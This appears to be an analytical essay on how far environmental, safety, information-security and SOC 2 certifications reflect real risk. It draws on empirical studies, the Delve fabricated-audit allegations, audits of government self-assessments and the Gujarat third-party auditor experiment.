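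In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which were certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, by December 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance with clean air rules. They accounted for earlier differences using each facility's record from 1995 and 1996, when the standard was unpublished or only a few months old.

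Selection worked differently here than in the safety studies. Facilities that had always or never complied were the least likely to join, at about 1% each, compared with 1.8% for those out of compliance about half the time. Larger facilities and those with more inspections were also more likely to join. The certificate seems to have attracted facilities with a problem they could fix, so a simple comparison with other facilities could understate its effect.

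Potoski and Prakash corrected for this with a two-step model. They first estimated each facility's chance of joining, then the effect of joining on compliance, adjusting for unobserved reasons to join. Joining reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 14 points), which they describe as about 25 days a year.

In the reported averages, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a much smaller gap than the estimated benefit. Most of that benefit therefore depends on the model, which implies that the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the certificate. The timing is also imprecise, because a facility certified late in 2001 counts as certified for the whole two years.

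To identify the effect, Potoski and Prakash assumed that a facility's emissions influence compliance only by influencing the decision to join. They justified this by arguing that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not amounts of pollution. Their results held without this assumption, but the model then relies on unobserved factors following a normal distribution. The argument also limits what the study can show about the environment, because if emissions and compliance are so loosely connected, a facility can improve its compliance and pollute as much as before.

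Evidence on whether ISO 14001 certification reduces pollution is mixed. In *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019) studied toxic releases by US makers of transport equipment and concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt the standard might be an effective policy. In an earlier version, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, they listed four studies that had found no relation between certification and environmental performance. They suggested that some heavy polluters may seek a certificate to ease public pressure and receive fewer inspections, in which case certification might do very little to reduce their pollution.

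Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) give another reason to be cautious about favourable results in their systematic review, *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*. They kept 94 of 2,796 papers that met their standards of relevance and rigour, and concluded that researchers use such similar aims and methods that their results tend to be predictable and optimistic. The review excluded one-sided success stories and papers with unclear methods, so promotional writing alone does not explain this optimism. The studies also measure outcomes as different as corporate image and waste, and a certificate could easily improve the first without reducing the second.

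### Differences among holders of the same certificate

An average effect can hide large differences between companies. Boiral and colleagues cite critical research that found many organisations with an ISO 14001 certificate had failed to connect the standard to their daily activities. This symbolic adoption may help explain why results for the same certificate vary so much.

In a Danish survey, Madsen and colleagues compared 630 workplaces that had safety certificates with 1,917 that did not, and gave each two scores from 0 to 100. The first covers processes, such as whether managers give safety priority and whether the workplace assesses its risks. The second covers prevention, such as safety instruction and efforts to reduce physical and chemical risks. Certification is supposed to improve the processes, which should improve prevention and so reduce injuries.

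A workplace counts as weak on a score in this table if it falls in the range of the lowest 40% of uncertified workplaces.

| Processes and prevention | Certified workplaces | Uncertified workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Strong on both | 69% | 45% |
| Strong processes, weak prevention | 15% | 15% |
| Weak processes, strong prevention | 10% | 15% |
| Weak on both | 7% | 25% |

Prevention was weak at 21% of certified workplaces, compared with 40% of uncertified ones. The certificate is therefore informative, but it does not guarantee the prevention a buyer is mainly looking for. Madsen and colleagues were surprised that some certified workplaces performed as badly as the worst uncertified ones, and concluded that audits do not identify and correct all of them.

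They also suggested that the workplaces with strong processes and weak prevention may be window dressing, adopting a system to look good to outsiders. Some of them probably are. But the pattern is no less common among uncertified workplaces, which have no certificate to protect. Among workplaces with strong processes, 18% of the certified ones have weak prevention, compared with 25% of the others. Strong processes are therefore a slightly better sign of good prevention in certified workplaces than in uncertified ones.

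The average prevention score was 63.9 for certified workplaces and 56.1 for uncertified ones, a gap of 7.8 points. Judging by the spread of the scores, two certified workplaces chosen at random would differ by about 17 points on average, more than twice that gap. A randomly chosen uncertified workplace would outscore a randomly chosen certified one about 36% of the time.

Some of this spread comes from differences between industries and from inconsistent answers. Employers' and employees' representatives filled in the questionnaires, and those at certified workplaces may know better which answers an auditor would like. The survey also covers only one period, so it cannot show whether certification raised the scores. Together with the accident study, it suggests that many certified workplaces already took safety more seriously than others before they applied for certification.

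The individual scores also show where a certificate is of little use to a buyer. Certified workplaces scored 27 points higher on integrating safety into management but no higher on assessing risks. Madsen and colleagues suggest that this is because Danish law requires all workplaces to assess risks. A requirement that nearly all companies already meet because of the law adds a point to a company's count but does not help a buyer choose between companies.

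### Information security: share prices instead of breaches

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. The research that Özmen and colleagues review mostly concerns companies' motives for seeking a certificate, the obstacles they face, and investors' reactions. A study like the Danish one would instead compare breaches before and after certification.

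Researchers usually measure that reaction with an event study. They estimate how a company's share price would have moved without the news, based on how it normally moves with the market, and subtract this estimate from the actual movement to get the abnormal return.

The results conflict. Özmen and colleagues summarise studies by Tejay and Shoraka, Hsu and colleagues, and Deane and colleagues. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) examined both ISO/IEC 27001 and Cyber Essentials, the British government scheme of basic controls.

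| Study | Certificate | Sample | Reaction of share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tejay and Shoraka | ISO/IEC 27001 | 32 companies | No significant effect |
| Hsu and colleagues | ISO/IEC 27001 | 25 companies | No evidence of a gain |
| Deane and colleagues | ISO/IEC 27001 | 111 announcements | Positive |
| Malliouris and Simpson | ISO/IEC 27001 | 76 certifications | Negative |
| Malliouris and Simpson | Cyber Essentials | 145 certifications | Positive |

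The share-price response was positive for Cyber Essentials, the basic British scheme, and negative for the more extensive international standard, ISO/IEC 27001, but this difference is more likely to have a commercial explanation than to reflect changes in security. Many British government departments require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers, so the certificate gives a company access to contracts. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can cost more than 50,000 euros and leads to further spending. Malliouris and Simpson add that investors may suspect a newly certified company of having had an unpublicised breach, because companies often invest in security after one.

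The size of the gains also suggests that investors were thinking about more than security. Deane and colleagues found an average abnormal return of 0.72% over the day of the announcement and the day before, which is $72 million for a company worth $10 billion. Özmen and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million, so the certificate would have to prevent about 15 average breaches to justify the rise through security alone. Preventing one catastrophic breach could also justify it, but additional sales seem a simpler explanation. Another study in the review, of 143 listed US companies, associated certification with higher profitability and labour productivity, which again are not measures of security.

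Research on motives supports the commercial explanation. *Certification as a compensation mechanism for weak regulation?* (Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind, 2026) analysed the spread of ISO/IEC 27001 across 128 countries from 2006 to 2017. Its results suggest that organisations use the certificate as a signal, especially where regulation is less strict. As in Spence's model, the certificate can work as a signal without making a company safer.

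One study in the review, by Garg and colleagues (2025), compared the risk of a share price crash at listed US companies that had suffered a breach with the risk at those that had not. It also tested whether an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate reduced that risk. According to Özmen and colleagues, the certificate did not entirely prevent crashes, but it signalled good governance and might improve the market's reaction to a breach. This is useful for shareholders, but it does not show whether certified companies have fewer breaches, which is what a customer wants to know.

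Lists of well-known breaches are a poor substitute. Suppose a certifier announces that none of the 20 companies with the largest breaches in the past two years held a certificate. If 2% of companies of that kind are certified and certification has no effect, the chance that all 20 are uncertified is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so the announcement would be almost no evidence. If 36% are certified, the share Özmen and colleagues found among 97 Finnish technology firms, the chance is about one in 7,500, and the same announcement would be strong evidence that certified companies differ from the rest.

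Even then, the list could not separate the effect of certification from existing differences between organisations that seek it and those that don't. It would also leave out smaller breaches and undetected ones. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can cover a single office, so whoever compiles the list has to decide how to treat a company that has a certificate for one branch and a breach in another.

A proper test would need a large sample. Suppose 10% of companies suffer a serious breach each year and certification reduces this to 8%, the same proportional effect that Viswanathan and colleagues found for injuries. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 3,200 certified companies and as many comparable uncertified ones for a year. They would also need a way to find breaches that does not depend on the companies' own vigilance.

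### A single threshold

An ISO certificate is pass or fail, so these studies compare organisations on either side of one threshold. Their results do not show how risk changes as an organisation satisfies more requirements, and a scheme with several tiers needs evidence of that.

Suppose a standard with 100 requirements reduces injuries by 20%. The first 30 requirements might produce the whole reduction, each requirement might contribute equally, or nothing might improve until a company meets the last few. A study of certified and uncertified companies would find a 20% reduction in all three cases. But a certification tier covering the first 50 requirements would provide the full benefit in the first case, about half in the second and none in the third.

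Madsen and colleagues cite a study of 149 companies with safety certificates in which accident rates fell further the longer a company had held its certificate. This is the closest finding to a gradient in this research. It could mean that companies learn to use the system, or that those with poor results give up their certificates and drop out of the comparison. In either case, the certificate stays the same over the years, so the finding does not support awarding a higher tier to a company that satisfies more requirements.

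Researchers could test tiers directly by following companies as they move from one tier of a scheme to the next and comparing them with similar companies that do not move. The scheme owner would have to release the dates of the moves, and the outcome data would have to come from a source that records both groups in the same way, as the injury registers do.

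## What SOC 2 reports and their failures show

A SOC 2 report is far more detailed than an ISO certificate and lists the company's controls one by one. A retailer comparing two such reports would be wrong to prefer the vendor with more controls, because each vendor chooses its own controls and the count depends heavily on how the vendor and its advisers write the list.

### Fixed criteria, chosen controls

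The AICPA sets the criteria for a SOC 2 examination, called the trust services criteria, in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. They describe what a company has to achieve, and the company mostly decides how.

The company first sets the boundary of the system the report will cover and chooses which categories to include. It then describes the system and lists the controls it uses to meet the criteria. The auditor judges whether these controls would meet the criteria if they worked. For a type 2 report, the auditor also designs tests of whether they worked, such as checking a sample of records, and writes down each result.

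Suppose a criterion requires the company to remove access that people no longer need. Vendor D has one control, personnel software that closes all of an employee's accounts on the day the employee leaves. Vendor E has three: managers report departures to the IT team, the IT team closes the accounts within ten days, and a supervisor reviews the list of users every quarter. Both vendors can receive a clean opinion. Vendor E has more controls, but its former employees may be able to log in for more than a week after they leave.

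Real reports differ by much more than this. The *2024 SOC Benchmark Report* (2025) from CBIZ, an American accounting and consulting firm, covered 73 SOC 2 reports. They had between 34 and 382 controls, averaging 124. The choice of categories explains only part of this range, since the number of controls for security alone, which every report included, ran from 29 to 375.

CBIZ describes 100 controls as a much more rigorous effort than 50, but it also advises that 50 to 60 are enough to cover security for most of its clients, and that more may only add cost. The second view seems better founded. According to CBIZ, compliance software often inflates the list by suggesting controls from a general checklist, and some auditors assign controls to every "point of focus" under a criterion, although AICPA's guidance does not call for this. A long list may therefore come from a company that has thought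 less about which controls it needs. CBIZ also had trouble counting the controls in some reports because the auditors had not given each one a unique label.

### What to look for in a report

A buyer should first check which system, period and categories a report covers. Of the 73 SOC 2 reports in CBIZ's sample, only ten covered processing integrity and five covered privacy. A retailer worried about an AI agent inventing refund policies would therefore find nothing in most such reports about whether the agent answers correctly, however many controls they listed.

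Across both types of SOC report, auditors took an average of 70 days after the reporting period ended to issue the report, and 215 days in the slowest case, so the results are months old when a buyer reads them.

An exception is a case where a test showed that a control had not worked as described. About 55% of the 193 reports contained at least one, and the most in any one report was 16. Common problems included missing approvals, neglected reviews of who has access, and accounts that stayed open after somebody left. Only 10.9% of the reports had a qualified opinion, in which the auditor states a reservation. If all of these also had exceptions, about four in five reports with exceptions still received a clean opinion.

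A clean opinion despite exceptions can be reasonable, because another control may make up for the one that failed. But CBIZ found clean opinions in reports with eight to ten exceptions, mostly in the same area. Auditors do not have to explain why they did not qualify an opinion, so a buyer has to ask. The content of exceptions matters more than their number. A late performance review and a former administrator who could still log in each count as one exception, but only the second gives anybody a way into the system.

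A report without exceptions may raise the question of whether the audit was rigorous enough, according to Pivot Point Security, a consultancy. Suppose a vendor leaves accounts open after 5% of employee departures and the auditor checks a random sample of 25 of them. The chance of finding no failure is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. An auditor who checks only five has a 77% chance of finding none. A buyer who penalised every exception would favour vendors whose auditors took small samples.

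Some controls have no test result because nothing triggered them during the period. An auditor cannot test how a company responds to security incidents if it had none. According to CBIZ, auditors used to note this in their audit opinion when it affected most of the controls for a criterion, but they no longer have to. The buyer therefore needs to look through the individual tests to find controls that the auditor reviewed but could not test in operation.

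The report also lists duties left to the customer, which are called complementary user entity controls. The vendor might assume, for example, that the retailer decides which of its staff can raise the agent's refund limit. CBIZ found an average of nine such duties per SOC 2 report and a maximum of 73. It recommends looking into any report that lists none, since customers nearly always have something to manage themselves.

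Finally, the buyer should look for excluded suppliers. About 90% of the 193 reports mentioned other companies on which the service depended, and 96% of those reports excluded all of these suppliers from the examination. For an AI agent, the excluded suppliers may include the company that runs the underlying language model. Exclusions also make control counts hard to compare. A vendor that moves its servers to a large cloud company may drop thirty controls from its list because the supplier now performs them, even though the vendor's security may well improve.

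### What studies of SOC reports have measured

*Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits* (Schoenfeld, 2024), the main academic study, covers who gets these audits and what they cost. It uses hand-collected data on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. About 29% had some type of SOC audit. The share was about 62% among information technology companies, and companies whose business involved managing other companies' data were more likely to have one.

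SOC audits were associated with an extra $900,000 a year in audit-related fees, an increase of 70%. Schoenfeld translates this into about 3,000 hours of work at an assumed $300 an hour. The estimate adjusts for industry and other characteristics, but it still compares companies that chose an audit with companies that did not.

Schoenfeld argues that if managers choose rationally, the audits are worth at least what they cost the company in fees. That is a sensible assumption about value, but it has little bearing on risk, because much of the value may come from extra sales, as with ISO/IEC 27001.

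In one of the reports Schoenfeld used, the accounting firm Ernst & Young evaluated 92 controls at Amazon Web Services (AWS), including ones for encrypted data transfers and software development. AWS is one of the world's largest cloud companies, yet its 92 controls are fewer than the average of 124 in CBIZ's SOC 2 reports. The two figures may not be in quite the same unit, but they make it hard to believe that the number of controls reflects either the size of a system or how well a company protects it.

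CBIZ counted the controls, exceptions, customer duties and suppliers listed in SOC reports. Its sample may not represent all such reports, and the firm sells companies advice on them.

Neither study compared breaches at companies with and without a SOC 2 report, so neither shows whether the reports are linked to fewer breaches. Such a comparison would be difficult because SOC 2 reports are confidential, and most of the companies in Schoenfeld's sample did not list their SOC audits online. Schoenfeld notes that the lack of public reports also prevents researchers from measuring how share prices react to them, as they have done for ISO/IEC 27001.

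KPMG (2024) studied more than 400 reports issued between 2021 and 2023 and found that 89% of the exceptions concerned manual controls. It concluded that manual controls are more likely to fail than automated ones. This may be true, since people forget things, but the percentage alone doesn't show it. If 89% of the controls tested were also manual, both kinds failed at the same rate.

### The allegations against Delve

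All of this assumes that an auditor performed the tests. In March 2026, a former customer of Delve, a startup whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits, alleged that no auditor had done so for hundreds of reports. Delve had reached a valuation of $300 million, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

DeepDelver (2026), the former customer who wrote *Delve* under a pseudonym, worked with users at other customers. The analysis uses a spreadsheet, public until December 2025, that linked to audit reports, including 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were type 2. DeepDelver alleged that Delve had generated the reports from a template that already contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion.

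DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software on employees' devices in 493 of the 494 reports, and the same grammatical mistake in 492. The most widely repeated version of this finding, that 493 reports were nearly identical, is broader than what DeepDelver counted. The shared sentences come from the description of the system, which the audited company is supposed to provide, though DeepDelver acknowledges that some other compliance firms help to write it. Shared wording in that section shows that Delve used a template, but it is not enough to show that nobody tested anything. Some of the files were duplicates or trial runs, so fewer than 494 customers were affected.

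The results of the tests are much stronger evidence, because only the auditor may write them. DeepDelver found the same procedures and conclusions in all 259 type 2 reports. In every one, the auditor reported being unable to test the same four controls because nothing had triggered them. There had supposedly been no security incidents, no significant changes among key staff and no departing customers. The fourth control required cybersecurity insurance, and the stated result was that no cyber incidents had occurred, which has no bearing on whether the company was insured.

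Coincidence is not a plausible explanation. If each company had only a one-in-twenty chance of a significant change among its key staff during the period, the chance that none of 259 unrelated companies had one would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. Duplicate files would raise that probability somewhat, but the identical wording, including a missing verb in the sentence on incidents, is further evidence against coincidence.

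DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's conclusions but still lacked the customer's description, network diagram and signature. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, had told customers in December that the spreadsheet linked to draft reports. Conclusions written in advance might be harmless if the auditor later replaced them with real ones, but DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for two customers and found no change except the auditor's digital signature. It said the same was true of the rest.

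Other allegations, such as made-up board minutes and false staff training records, rely more on DeepDelver's own account of using the software. The price is at least consistent with that account. DeepDelver's employer paid $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, with ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. If the whole fee went to the penetration test, it would cover only $30 an hour and leave nothing for either audit. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan instead of the penetration test.

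Delve denies the allegations. It said that it "does not fake evidence" or sign audit reports, that its templates help customers organise their evidence, and that independent, licensed audit firms issue the reports. The Tech reported that Kaushik attributed the posts to "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". Delve offered its customers a new audit and a penetration test for free.

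Delve's statement that independent firms issue the reports does not answer DeepDelver's main allegation, that Delve wrote the tests and results itself. An independent firm could have signed every report after Delve had written them. Delve or the audit firms could refute the allegation by producing the auditors' working papers, which should contain the samples and evidence for each customer.

Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, soon parted ways with it. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed the split, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. In April 2026, two people filed an amended class action in a federal court in Texas against Delve, Mercor and the maker of LiteLLM. According to ComplianceHub's summary of the complaint, attackers had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used software library,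 and Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, lost data as a result. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve, and the complaint alleges that both were based on fabricated evidence.

These claims are unproven. Even if the court accepts that the audit was a sham, the plaintiffs would still have to connect it to the breach. The attackers got in by taking over the account that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions. A thorough auditor might have noticed that the account was poorly protected, or might have tested other things and missed this.

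A count of controls would not have exposed any of this. Oliver reports in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that DeepDelver also examined 322 of the public web pages where Delve's customers present their security, and 321 showed the same set of SOC 2 controls. A buyer comparing these companies by number of controls would almost always have found a tie. The same buyer would probably have preferred one of them to an honestly examined company, because the template had a full list of controls and no exceptions.

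### How the accounting profession has responded

Accountants had worried about this kind of work before the Delve allegations. AICPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* refers to a December 2022 alert that warned that auditors might rely on SOC 2 software without checking whether it worked and whether its information was complete.

In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reported that dozens of software vendors promise compliance within weeks or even hours, and that some refer customers to small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, complained of reports that are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman and the other firms quoted in the article lose business to cheaper competitors, so they have an interest in this criticism. But O'Brien's description closely matches what DeepDelver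 published a few weeks later.

The article advises companies to ask how many staff an audit firm has, how it takes samples, and how it fared in peer review, where other accountants inspect its work. A buyer can ask the same questions about the firm that signed a vendor's report. These questions are more useful than counting controls because they concern whether the tests took place.

AICPA then changed its instructions to peer reviewers. Under its May 2026 guidance, described in the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a firm fails to meet professional standards if its SOC 2 reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients rather than tailored to each one. AICPA warns that looking at one engagement is often not enough. If a reviewer sees signs of trouble, such as unrealistic timetables, the next step may be to compare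 about five engagements from different partners. AICPA planned to contact the leaders of such reviews directly, starting in June.

Comparing reports is a sensible response to this problem, because each leaked report might have looked plausible by itself, but anyone who put five side by side would have noticed the repeated results. Comparison would work less well against a firm that varied its wording, for example by having a language model rewrite the template for each client. Reviewers would then have to check the evidence to confirm that the sampled records exist.

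AICPA is also exploring a SOC Quality Center, which could give participating firms a badge of quality. This would raise the same question as the badges that companies already hold, which is how much worse the firms without one are. Under either measure, the examined company still selects and pays its auditor. Economists have tested the effects of this arrangement in experiments with environmental auditors in India.

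The AICPA's proposed revision of the trust services criteria could change what a company has to achieve, but it cannot by itself stop an auditor from signing results that somebody else has written.

### Breached companies that held a report

The number of companies that suffered a breach despite having a SOC 2 report means very little unless we know how common the reports are.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 vendors have a SOC 2 report, and 50 of the 1,000 suffer a breach in a given year. This table shows what different shares of report holders among those 50 would imply.

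| Share of breached vendors with a report | Names on the list | Breach rate with a report | Breach rate without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 3.75% | 10% |
| 80% | 40 | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 45 | 5.6% | 2.5% |

Suppose 5% of vendors are breached and 80% of all vendors have a SOC 2 report. If 80% of breached vendors also have one, the breach rate is the same with or without a report, so a report does not help predict a breach. If only 60% of breached vendors have one, vendors with a report have well under half the risk of those without. Even then, a critic could publish a list of 30 breached companies with clean reports, which would look damning.

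Breached companies also have to be compared with others in the same industry. Suppose 62% of the large technology companies that suffered a breach had a SOC audit. That would be more than twice Schoenfeld's figure of 29% for the whole S&P 500, but the figure for technology companies is also 62%, so the breached ones would be no more likely to have an audit than technology companies in general.

Companies that handle a lot of customer data are more likely to have a SOC audit and are probably also more exposed to attack, so equal breach rates would not prove that the audits are useless.

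Fabricated reports also distort comparisons of breach rates between vendors with and without a report. Suppose vendors that were properly examined have a breach rate of 4%, vendors without a report have a rate of 8%, and a quarter of reports are fabricated and come from vendors no safer than those without one. The average rate among report holders is then 5%. A study that recorded only whether a vendor had a report would underestimate how much safer the properly examined vendors are, and a buyer who relied on that average would underestimate the risk of a vendor with a fabricated report.

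## What happens when assessments and auditors are checked

The Delve allegations came to light because a former customer compared hundreds of reports. A more direct check is to assess the same company twice, the second time using an assessor who gains nothing from a good result. The difference between the two results shows how much error the first one contained.

### A claimed 104 and an assessed −142

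US defence contractors report a score for the 110 requirements behind CMMC Level 2, and many calculate it themselves. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its score was −142, where the lowest possible score is −203. MORSECORP did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company admitted these facts in a $4.6 million settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

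A score of 104 means at most six requirements were unmet. A score of −142 means the company lost 252 points, so under the scheme's point values at least 56 requirements were unmet, more than half the list. A decline during the eighteen months between the two scores does not convincingly explain the difference, because MORSECORP admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023.

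The 246-point gap in this case doesn't show that other contractors' scores are off by a similar amount. According to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*, the government learned of the case from the company's own head of security, who received $851,000 of the settlement. Such a case needs an insider who knows the true state of the controls, a gap large enough to justify a lawsuit, and evidence that the company knew about the gap. The government's cyber-fraud initiative had produced only nine settlements between 2021 and this one, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). If insiders came forward only about gaps of 100 points or more, the average gap among the cases would be at least 100 points even if the typical contractor was off by five.

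The Department of Defense's scoring rules, the *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), assign a "Low" confidence level to any score that a contractor generates itself.

Surveys suggest that many contractors admit to serious gaps. The average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026), and a contractor trying to appear compliant would be unlikely to report 51. But the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident that their score was accurate fell from 89% to 65% over the same year. The scores may have become less accurate, or contractors may have learned how demanding the requirements are. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, commissioned the survey.

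Results from outside assessments are more useful. MeriTalk reported that 63% of surveyed contractors that had undergone one said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all had paid for outside help to prepare, so the more than a third that failed had presumably thought they were ready. The figure does not show by how much they failed. In July 2026, the Defense Department paused third-party assessments to review the programme, which interrupted such comparisons.

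### Government agencies that grade themselves

Public auditors often check agencies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing, so their findings are a better guide to ordinary error than lawsuits are. In 2020–21, the Australian National Audit Office reviewed the cybersecurity self-assessments of 18 large government bodies. The government required each to reach a level called "Managing", which depended on four of the Essential Eight strategies. Five claimed to have reached it, but the auditors found adequate evidence for only one.

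For the other four, either the body could not produce the evidence or the auditors' tests contradicted the claim. Missing evidence does not prove that a control is missing, so some of the four claims may still have been true. Five claims are too few to give a reliable rate. If they were a random sample, the true share of unsupported claims could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

Some bodies instead underrated themselves, reporting that they had not fully implemented a strategy when the auditors thought they had. They attributed this to differing interpretations of what the requirements covered. Self-assessments therefore contain honest confusion as well as exaggeration. But if a buyer looks only at top ratings, the errors will mostly be overstatements, because organisations that underrate themselves do not appear there.

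A second audit by the Australian National Audit Office that year included three bodies that had claimed to have fully implemented at least one of the four strategies. Two were wrong about one strategy each. One of the two bodies was the Attorney-General's Department, which administered the government-wide security rules but had not fully implemented the strategy on patching operating systems. Neither the department nor the two other agencies responsible for cybersecurity policy had a process for verifying self-assessments.

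None of these bodies needed a good rating to win customers, so it seems scores can be too high even without a commercial motive. The Australian National Audit Office called the problem "optimism bias" in *Administration of the Revised Protective Security Policy Framework*. A parliamentary committee shared its concern and asked the government to consider outside checks, according to iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity*.

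State auditors in New South Wales checked nine agencies and found that every one had overstated its maturity on at least one of 20 mandatory requirements, according to iTnews' *NSW gov cyber security progress "insufficient", audit finds*. Seven could not support their Essential Eight ratings with evidence, and seven had signed the standard attestation without adapting its wording to their situation.

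The first of these findings is compatible with agencies getting most of their ratings right. If each rating independently had a 12% chance of being too high, an agency with 20 ratings would have a 92% chance of at least one overstatement, and there would be about a 50% chance that all nine agencies had one. In 2025, 59% of reporting agencies in the state said that no outside party had reviewed their cybersecurity, according to Government News' *NSW agencies have ineffective cybersecurity controls*.

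The British government got a worse result when it moved from self-assessment to independent review of its cybersecurity. Officials had used departments' unverified self-assessments to estimate that 25% of government organisations met the minimum cybersecurity standards in 2022. In April 2023, the government began to have independent assessors review departments' most important systems. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* concluded in January 2025 that resilience was lower than the government had previously estimated. An official later told members of parliament that the government had been "probably unrealistic in relying upon self-assessment", Computer Weekly reported. The new scheme also used different requirements, so the difference between the two results does not measure the error in the self-assessments.

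None of these audits measured the average gap between claimed and verified scores. The Australian review of 18 bodies comes closest, but it supports only the conclusion that a self-awarded top rating is weak evidence.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Outside auditors are supposed to solve this problem, but the audited company usually chooses and pays them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor.

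In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

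The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a reformed system and left the others under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the readings were.
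3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places in the plant.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

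Near the end, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect these checks. This allowed a comparison of auditors' accuracy under the two systems. The last row of this table is based on the assumption that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as a violation.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
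| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |

Under the old system, a plant that broke a limit had about a two-in-three chance of a passing result for that pollutant. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The false readings also clustered just below the legal limit. For dust and soot in chimney gases, auditors under the old system placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The repeat measurements put only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If the cluster had come from plants cleaning their emissions only as much as the law required, the repeat measurements would have shown it too. Auditors seem to have preferred readings that were low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious.

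In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the reformed system, so better auditors do not explain the improvement. Checking an auditor's qualifications, as most accreditation does, would have missed this difference.

### Cleaner plants with worse reports

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at the plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

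In the same survey, the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Many of these plants were still over the limit afterwards, so a scheme that awarded one point for each limit met would have missed most of the improvement.

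The auditors' reports were even more misleading. Over the two years, auditors reported 83% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 68% under the reformed one. A buyer choosing a supplier from these reports would have favoured the plants under the old system, which polluted more. When a scheme tightens its audits, its average scores are likely to fall at first. Comparing a strict scheme with a lenient one can therefore easily favour the wrong companies.

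The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, since every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The parts probably also depend on each other, since paying auditors centrally does little if a plant can still pay them on the side and nobody repeats the measurements.

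Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in other sectors. The Gujarat regulator had powers that no certification body has. In the year before the study, it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so a plant could lose a lot of money if an auditor honestly reported high pollution. Two teams measuring the same chimney can also expect similar numbers, whereas two competent assessors may disagree about whether a company "manages the risk of harmful outputs". Repeating a set of hostile messages to an AI agent is more like measuring a chimney, provided the vendor has not changed the agent in between.

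There is some evidence from credit ratings that payment affects judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia (2011) of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Better audits and fewer data breaches

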